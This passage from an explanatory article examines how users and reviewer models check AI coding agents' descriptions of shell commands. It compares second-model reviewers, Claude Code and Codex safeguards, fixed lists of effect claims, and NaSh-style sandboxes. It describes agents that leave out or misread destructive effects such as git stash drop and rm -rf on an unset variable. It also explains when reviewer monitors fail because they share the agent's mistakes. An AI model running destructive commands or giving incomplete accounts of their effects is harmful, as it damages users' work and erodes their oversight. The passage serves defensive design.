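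| Omitted effect | If the user knows the tool | Often | Yes, for the effects listed | Yes |
| Hidden effect | No | If it reads the script | If the checker reads the script | Usually |
| Local conditions | Rarely | If it has the details | Partly | Yes, for current conditions |
| Misread request | Sometimes | If it has the request | Sometimes | If the user inspects the result |

**Showing the command.** This takes no extra work, and a misunderstanding by the model can't change the command's text. Claude Code shows the command under the description, and VS Code's *Use tools with agents* tells users to inspect the command and its output in the chat. An expert could find both the misread `drop` and the omitted deletion this way, but most people who can do that didn't need the description. The command also doesn't show what a script does or whether `$BUILD` has a value.

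**A second model** helps less the more often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose the agent's own descriptions make 90% of harmful commands sound harmless, as in the second case above. If a second model independently missed a fifth of those, both models would miss 18% of harmful commands, and the risk would fall from 0.92% to 0.19%. If it missed three-fifths because the two models shared many mistakes, the risk would fall only to 0.56%. If each model also independently flagged 2% of harmless commands, the user would get nearly twice as many false alarms as with one model.

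Agents already use a second model, but to make decisions rather than improve descriptions. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a separate agent sees the planned action and recent context, and can approve the action without asking the user, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar reviewer, which has used Sonnet 5 by default for most users since July, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). When the agent is also a Claude model, it may share some gaps in knowledge with the reviewer.

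A reviewer that sees the conversation can compare the command with the user's request, so it may catch the last kind of mistake. But the conversation may also contain the false assumption that misled the agent. OpenAI's abandoned risk assessment avoided that problem by leaving out the request, so it couldn't make the comparison.

Some dangerous commands are common enough to justify specific safeguards. In June 2026, Claude Code's auto mode began blocking `git stash drop` and several other destructive Git commands unless the user had asked to discard local work. In July, Anthropic made it ask before running `rm -rf` on a variable whose value it couldn't determine from the context. These changes address the `drop` and `$BUILD` examples, but only because somebody had anticipated such cases.

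**Checkable claims about effects.** Instead of describing the command freely, the model could fill in a fixed list:

- Deletes: the newest stash entry
- Overwrites: nothing
- Sends over the network: unknown, depends on the tests
- Changes settings: nothing
- Runs other code: whatever the project defines as `npm test`

Asking an agent what a command deletes turns an omission into a false statement. "Run tests on a clean tree" contains no claim about deletion, so a detector that checks claims would miss the omission. "Deletes: nothing" is a claim, and a program could refute it by looking up `git stash drop` in the manual. Even without a checker, the question should help a model that can identify the deletion but would otherwise leave it out. It wouldn't help an agent that mistakes `drop` for a command that restores the changes, because that agent would still answer "nothing".

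The "unknown" entry matters because a model that had to choose between yes and no might guess that the tests send nothing, and the user couldn't tell that it had guessed. OpenAI's risk categories included some of the same risks, such as data deletion, data exfiltration (sending data out) and system modification. But the model had to pick the categories that applied, so leaving one out could mean that it had ruled out the risk or hadn't assessed it.

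Running the command in a sandbox gives the user a record of what it did instead of a prediction. Gyawali and colleagues propose a shell called NaSh that lists every file or folder a command added, deleted or modified. This could catch a misread command, a deletion the explanation left out, a script with unexpected effects or a variable without a value, because the list doesn't depend on anyone understanding the command. For the log-file request, a user could check the list for deleted files that should have been kept. The paper describes a design but reports no measurements, so we don't know how well NaSh would work in practice.

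The timing depends on how the sandbox stores changes. One method keeps them in a separate layer, called an overlay, and leaves the real files alone until the user accepts the result. That suits an approval prompt, since the user can inspect the effects first. But other programs can't use the new files until the user accepts them, and after that the user can't undo the change. Gyawali and colleagues therefore prefer to let the command change the real files at once while the system keeps the old versions. The user can then undo one command much later, even after running others, although later work may depend on the files that the undo changes.

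A mistake takes less time to repair when the command is easy to undo, though the command's description is no more likely to be accurate. In the earlier example, a harmful command took five hours to repair, so with a risk of 0.92% it was worth spending a minute to check each command. If the repair took ten minutes instead, approving without a check would lose an average of about six seconds per command, so spending a minute on each check would waste time. The user still has to notice the damage, and Gyawali and colleagues point out that this is harder for someone who didn't write the command.

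Network traffic is the main exception. A sandbox can't take back data that has left the machine or cancel an order placed with another service. NaSh would block such traffic unless the user allowed it, and OpenAI's documentation gives the same default for Codex on a user's own computer. Blocking is safe, but a trial run may then stop at the first download and never reach the step that deletes something.

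Codex's ordinary sandbox limits the damage a misunderstood command can do but, unlike the one in NaSh, doesn't list the command's effects for the user to check. For folders under version control, OpenAI recommends letting Codex write inside the project and ask for approval when it needs more access. That boundary would stop many harmful commands, however they were described. It would not stop commands that delete files inside the project or commands the user had just approved to run outside it.
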